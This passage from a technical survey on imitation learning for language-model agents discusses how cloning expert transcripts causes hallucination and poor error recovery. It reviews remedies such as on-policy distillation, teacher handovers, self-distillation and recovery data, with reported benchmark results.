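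Gao's main worry is that this failure happens without warning. A transcript could in theory include everything the expert knew, but people rely on far too much unstated knowledge for that to work in practice. A model that knows more than the expert has the opposite problem and learns to gather information it doesn't need. Even with the same information, a model that is worse than the expert at mental arithmetic will copy the expert's habits and use a calculator too rarely.

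Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, follow what happens after the guess. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the expert, who has been told which is which, always finds the prize. A model of these recordings picks a box at random. It then treats its own choice as evidence of what the expert knew, and so predicts the prize with certainty when the true chance is one half. The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which say nothing about the hidden cause:

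$$P(u\mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = P(u).$$

If the model opens its box and finds the frog, the recordings don't help, because they give that outcome a probability of zero. The programming agent has the same problem when it reads "No such file". Ortega and colleagues add that the problem disappears when the observations reveal $u$, which agrees with the exception Spencer and colleagues made for influences a policy can't observe.

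### Testing Gao's argument

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the claim about facts. They asked a pretrained model each trivia question 12 times and counted its wrong answers to identify unfamiliar questions. Then they fine-tuned three copies. The first was trained on the correct answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers the less familiar the test questions were. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to the unfamiliar questions, and it did the same for unfamiliar test questions. The third was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, but for randomly chosen questions, and how often it abstained did not depend on how familiar the test questions were.

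In a multiple-choice version, the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were B half the time and C the other half. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C. This result supports Gao's account of where the guess comes from. It also shows that ordinary cloning can produce an admission of ignorance if the labels fit the learner's knowledge instead of the expert's.

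*KARL* (2026) points out that models differ in what they know, so the "I don't know" labels have to be made again for each one. This makes the data harder to share. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) studies the alternative of keeping only training examples whose claims the base model already knows. An earlier study, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), found that models learn new facts slowly in fine-tuning and that filtering out those facts helps.

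"Miscalibrated" can be misleading, though, because 70% is the right probability for `src` in the file example. The model's text leaves out the doubt that its probabilities contain. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) uses the model's token probabilities to choose which questions to teach it to abstain on. On six models, the researchers detected no difference between this method and one that needs correctness labels. Drilling the model on the same hard questions without teaching it to abstain did not reduce hallucination. The method misses facts that the model gets wrong with high confidence, which Gao's formula alone doesn't explain.

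Fine-tuning isn't the only source of hallucinations. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that hallucinations appear as soon as a model starts to acquire knowledge. This fits Gao's argument, because Gao treats pretraining as cloning too, and the people who write general text also know things that the model doesn't.

Gao expects reinforcement learning to reward calibration, but warns that a flawed reward brings other problems. Kang and colleagues' experiments show how much the reward matters. A correct answer received a reward of 2 and a wrong one −3, so a model that answers correctly with probability $p$ has an expected reward of $2p-3(1-p) = 5p-3$. When abstaining received 0, answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only if $p > 0.6$, and the model learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining received −3, the same as a wrong answer, guessing was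 never worse than abstaining, and the model guessed.

### Teachers that correct the model's own text

*On-policy distillation* lets the model, called the student, write the text, while a stronger model, the teacher, supplies its probabilities for each next token. Training then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_\theta}\left[D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_E(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right],$$

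where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_E$ the teacher and $D_{KL}$ a measure of how much their predictions differ. Suppose that after the failed command the student repeats it with probability 0.9 and lists the folder with probability 0.1, while the teacher's probabilities are 0.05 and 0.95. The difference is $0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.05}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.95}\approx 2.4$. If training reverses the student's preference, it falls to about 0.02. Transcripts without errors would never have produced this correction.

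However, a weak student's early runs often make little progress, and many commercial models don't provide their probabilities. Li and colleagues therefore adapted DAgger, using the teacher's written turns as labels and randomly switching control between student and teacher from turn to turn. Such switching disturbed human drivers in Kelly and colleagues' experiments, but a teacher that rereads the whole history before each turn doesn't have to cope with a steering delay. In a second version, control passes only once, from student to teacher. The table gives the share of 466 real software problems solved by each of two students, which have about 4 and 8 billion parameters.

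| Training | Smaller student | Larger student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Successful teacher transcripts | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| One handover to the teacher | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Switching turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Plain cloning accounts for most of the improvement, partly because it taught the smaller student to submit a solution at all, raising its submission rate from 52.1% to 97.6%. Some of the smaller gaps in the table could be chance, but the order is the same for both students. Li and colleagues also measured the difference between student and teacher on the student's own text. Under cloning, this difference fell to about 0.10, then gradually rose to 0.126 with further training. With mixed control, it stayed near 0.10.

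Lauffer and colleagues had the student hand over to the expert once, at a random point in the first 30 turns. In one run, the student failed to find a bug in 29 turns, and the expert then found it, wrote a fix and tested it. The researchers kept only runs that passed the project's tests, and trained only on the expert's turns. The 32-billion-parameter agent solved 31.2% of 500 problems at first, 36.0% after training on another 3,000 complete expert runs, and 40.0% after training on 2,000 complete runs and 961 with a handover. The last two training sets are almost the same size, so the difference in scores is more likely due to the kind of data than the amount, although it is only 20 problems.

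Training on the student's turns as well lowered the result to 31.8%, which wiped out nearly all of the gain. Failed commands are useful as part of the state, but the agent learns to produce them when it is trained on them as labels. Keeping only runs that passed the tests wasn't enough either, because some of them contained long loops, and leaving those in lowered the result by 3.6 points.

Other evidence suggests the mismatch matters less than these results imply. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) combined the abilities of several teachers in one student and found that well-tuned training on the teachers' own text did about as well as on-policy distillation. It also cites work in which a student trained by cloning matched its teacher when both started from the same base model. Such a student presumably makes fewer errors, as in Spencer and colleagues'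 easy regime.

### When the teacher has seen the answer

In *self-distillation*, the teacher is a copy of the student that has also read a reference solution. The states come from the student's own text, so covariate shift is no longer the difficulty, but Gao's problem returns. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) finds that students trained this way become overconfident because they learn to write like a teacher that has evidence they lack.

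*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) predicts that the student's uncertainty can instead go up. The two papers use different losses. In the earlier example, the file is in `src` in 70% of projects. If an informed teacher gives the right folder a probability of 0.98, the best student under the loss $D_{KL}(\pi_E\|\pi_\theta)$ averages the teachers' probabilities and gives `src` 0.69. Under the reverse, $D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_E)$, which the formula above uses, the best student averages their logarithms and gives `src` about 0.83, but the student doesn't learn to look in the folder under either loss.

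*DAPD* (2026) reports that giving teacher and student the same information reduces the false confidence. In the experiments of *DOPD* (2026), doing so removed the false confidence but also most of the benefit. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) proposes a more practical rule, under which extra information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it observes when deployed. For example, a file path is safe if the student can list the folders and the teacher's transcript shows the folders being listed.

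### Transcripts that include mistakes

A developer can also give a language model recovery data by including errors and their corrections in the transcripts. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found that the results depend on whose errors the data contains. A model was fine-tuned on pairs of wrong and right solutions, then asked to solve mathematics problems and revise its answers without feedback. Its accuracy rose by only 1.8 percentage points between the first and second attempts. During training, it got better at correcting a fixed set of old mistakes but worse at correcting its own. In programming tasks, fine-tuning raised the model's success at repairing another model's programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, but its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3% when it revised its own.

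Some models hardly revised anything. When Kumar and colleagues added pairs in which both answers were correct, the fine-tuned model's accuracy was 55.0% on both attempts, and no answer changed from wrong to right or back. This resembles the copying of previous actions in Wen and colleagues' experiments. Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. It first trains the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's, then trains both with a bonus proportional to $r_2-r_1$, the change in correctness. With SCoRe, accuracy in mathematics rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second.

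An agent's task is easier in one respect, because a failed command usually produces an error message. *ReTerm* (2026) describes a method that suits errors like the missing file. It saves the computer's state when an agent fails, then restores that state and has a stronger model continue. Filters remove continuations that only repeat failed commands. The method yielded about 10,000 recovery transcripts, and training computes the loss only on the stronger model's tokens.

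*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) has the most informative comparison. Its agents operate ordinary computer programs and must notice and repair an error made earlier in the task. The researchers fine-tuned one model on recovery transcripts and another on the same amount of text from successful runs of the same tasks.

| Training | Recovery score | Solved from a clean start within three tries |
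|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 13.8% |
| Recovery runs | 35.2% | 24.5% |

Recovery data helped even when nobody had planted an error, presumably because the agent makes plenty of its own.

Inventing errors takes less work than collecting real ones. *PALADIN* (2025) inserted tool failures into existing transcripts and had a stronger model write the recoveries, which produced more than 50,000 examples. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) describes inserting a wrong tool call and its error message before an expert's step and keeping that step as the label. Like the chopstick method, this disturbs the state but leaves the action unchanged, so the label is correct only if the expert's step is still right after the error. The step is still right after a search that found nothing, but not after a command that deleted the file it needs.

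*CLEANER* (2026) does the opposite and reports gains from removing errors from its reinforcement learning data when the model later corrected them. The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because both avoid reinforcing mistakes. Reinforcement learning on a successful run rewards every turn in it, including the failed ones. Lauffer and colleagues avoided this harm by leaving the student's turns out of the loss. Deleting the errors also prevents it, but the agent then loses the examples of recovering from them.

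In Zhang, Chen and colleagues' *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), the model tries a few other actions at each state in the expert's transcripts and records the results, including error messages, without a teacher's corrections. One version first trains the model to predict these results and then to imitate the expert. In another, the model writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better, and learns to produce both the explanation and the expert's action.

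Both versions beat plain imitation for all three models in all eight test environments. With one 8-billion-parameter model, success at a simulated shopping site rose from 47.3% to 58.6% with one version and 58.2% with the other, and an eighth of the demonstrations was enough to beat imitation of the full set. Explanations written without trying the alternatives lowered success to 25.0%. Each experiment goes only one step off the expert's path, so the data show what a mistake leads to but not how to recover from it. The improvement may therefore come mostly from making fewer mistakes.

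### Where the comparison with robots fails

A language model agent can reread its whole history, up to a limit, so it can count its failed commands, whereas the robot in *VREgo* couldn't tell how long it had been waiting. But the history is part of the agent's state, so its mistakes stay there too. A robot that has straightened a crooked block is back in a state the expert knows. An agent that finds the right file after an error still has the error message in its history, so it can come close to the expert's states but never return to them exactly.

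A language model agent can easily undo many of its wrong steps by reversing an edit or starting again from a saved copy, so $u$, the added loss from a single mistake in Ross and colleagues' bound, is often small. This also makes recovery data easy to collect. A computer can restore failed states many times, and a teacher model can label each one without the fatigue or slow reactions of a drone pilot.

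Pretraining also covers much that fine-tuning omits. General text contains many error messages and advice about them, so a model has seen "No such file" even if its fine-tuning data never includes it. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* reports that a small student model continuing from its own failed partial solutions still reached the right answer in 37% of cases, compared with 77% for a copy that was given the solution.

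Fine-tuning can make this wider ability hard to use. When Zhang and colleagues made their cloned models reason at length before acting, which the transcripts had not shown, the success rate at the shopping site fell from 47.3% to 0%. In a simulated household it fell from 80.5% to 25.8%, roughly the model's rate before fine-tuning. Some actions also can't be undone, even on a computer. For example, an agent that has emailed the wrong customers can't take the message back by rereading the transcript.
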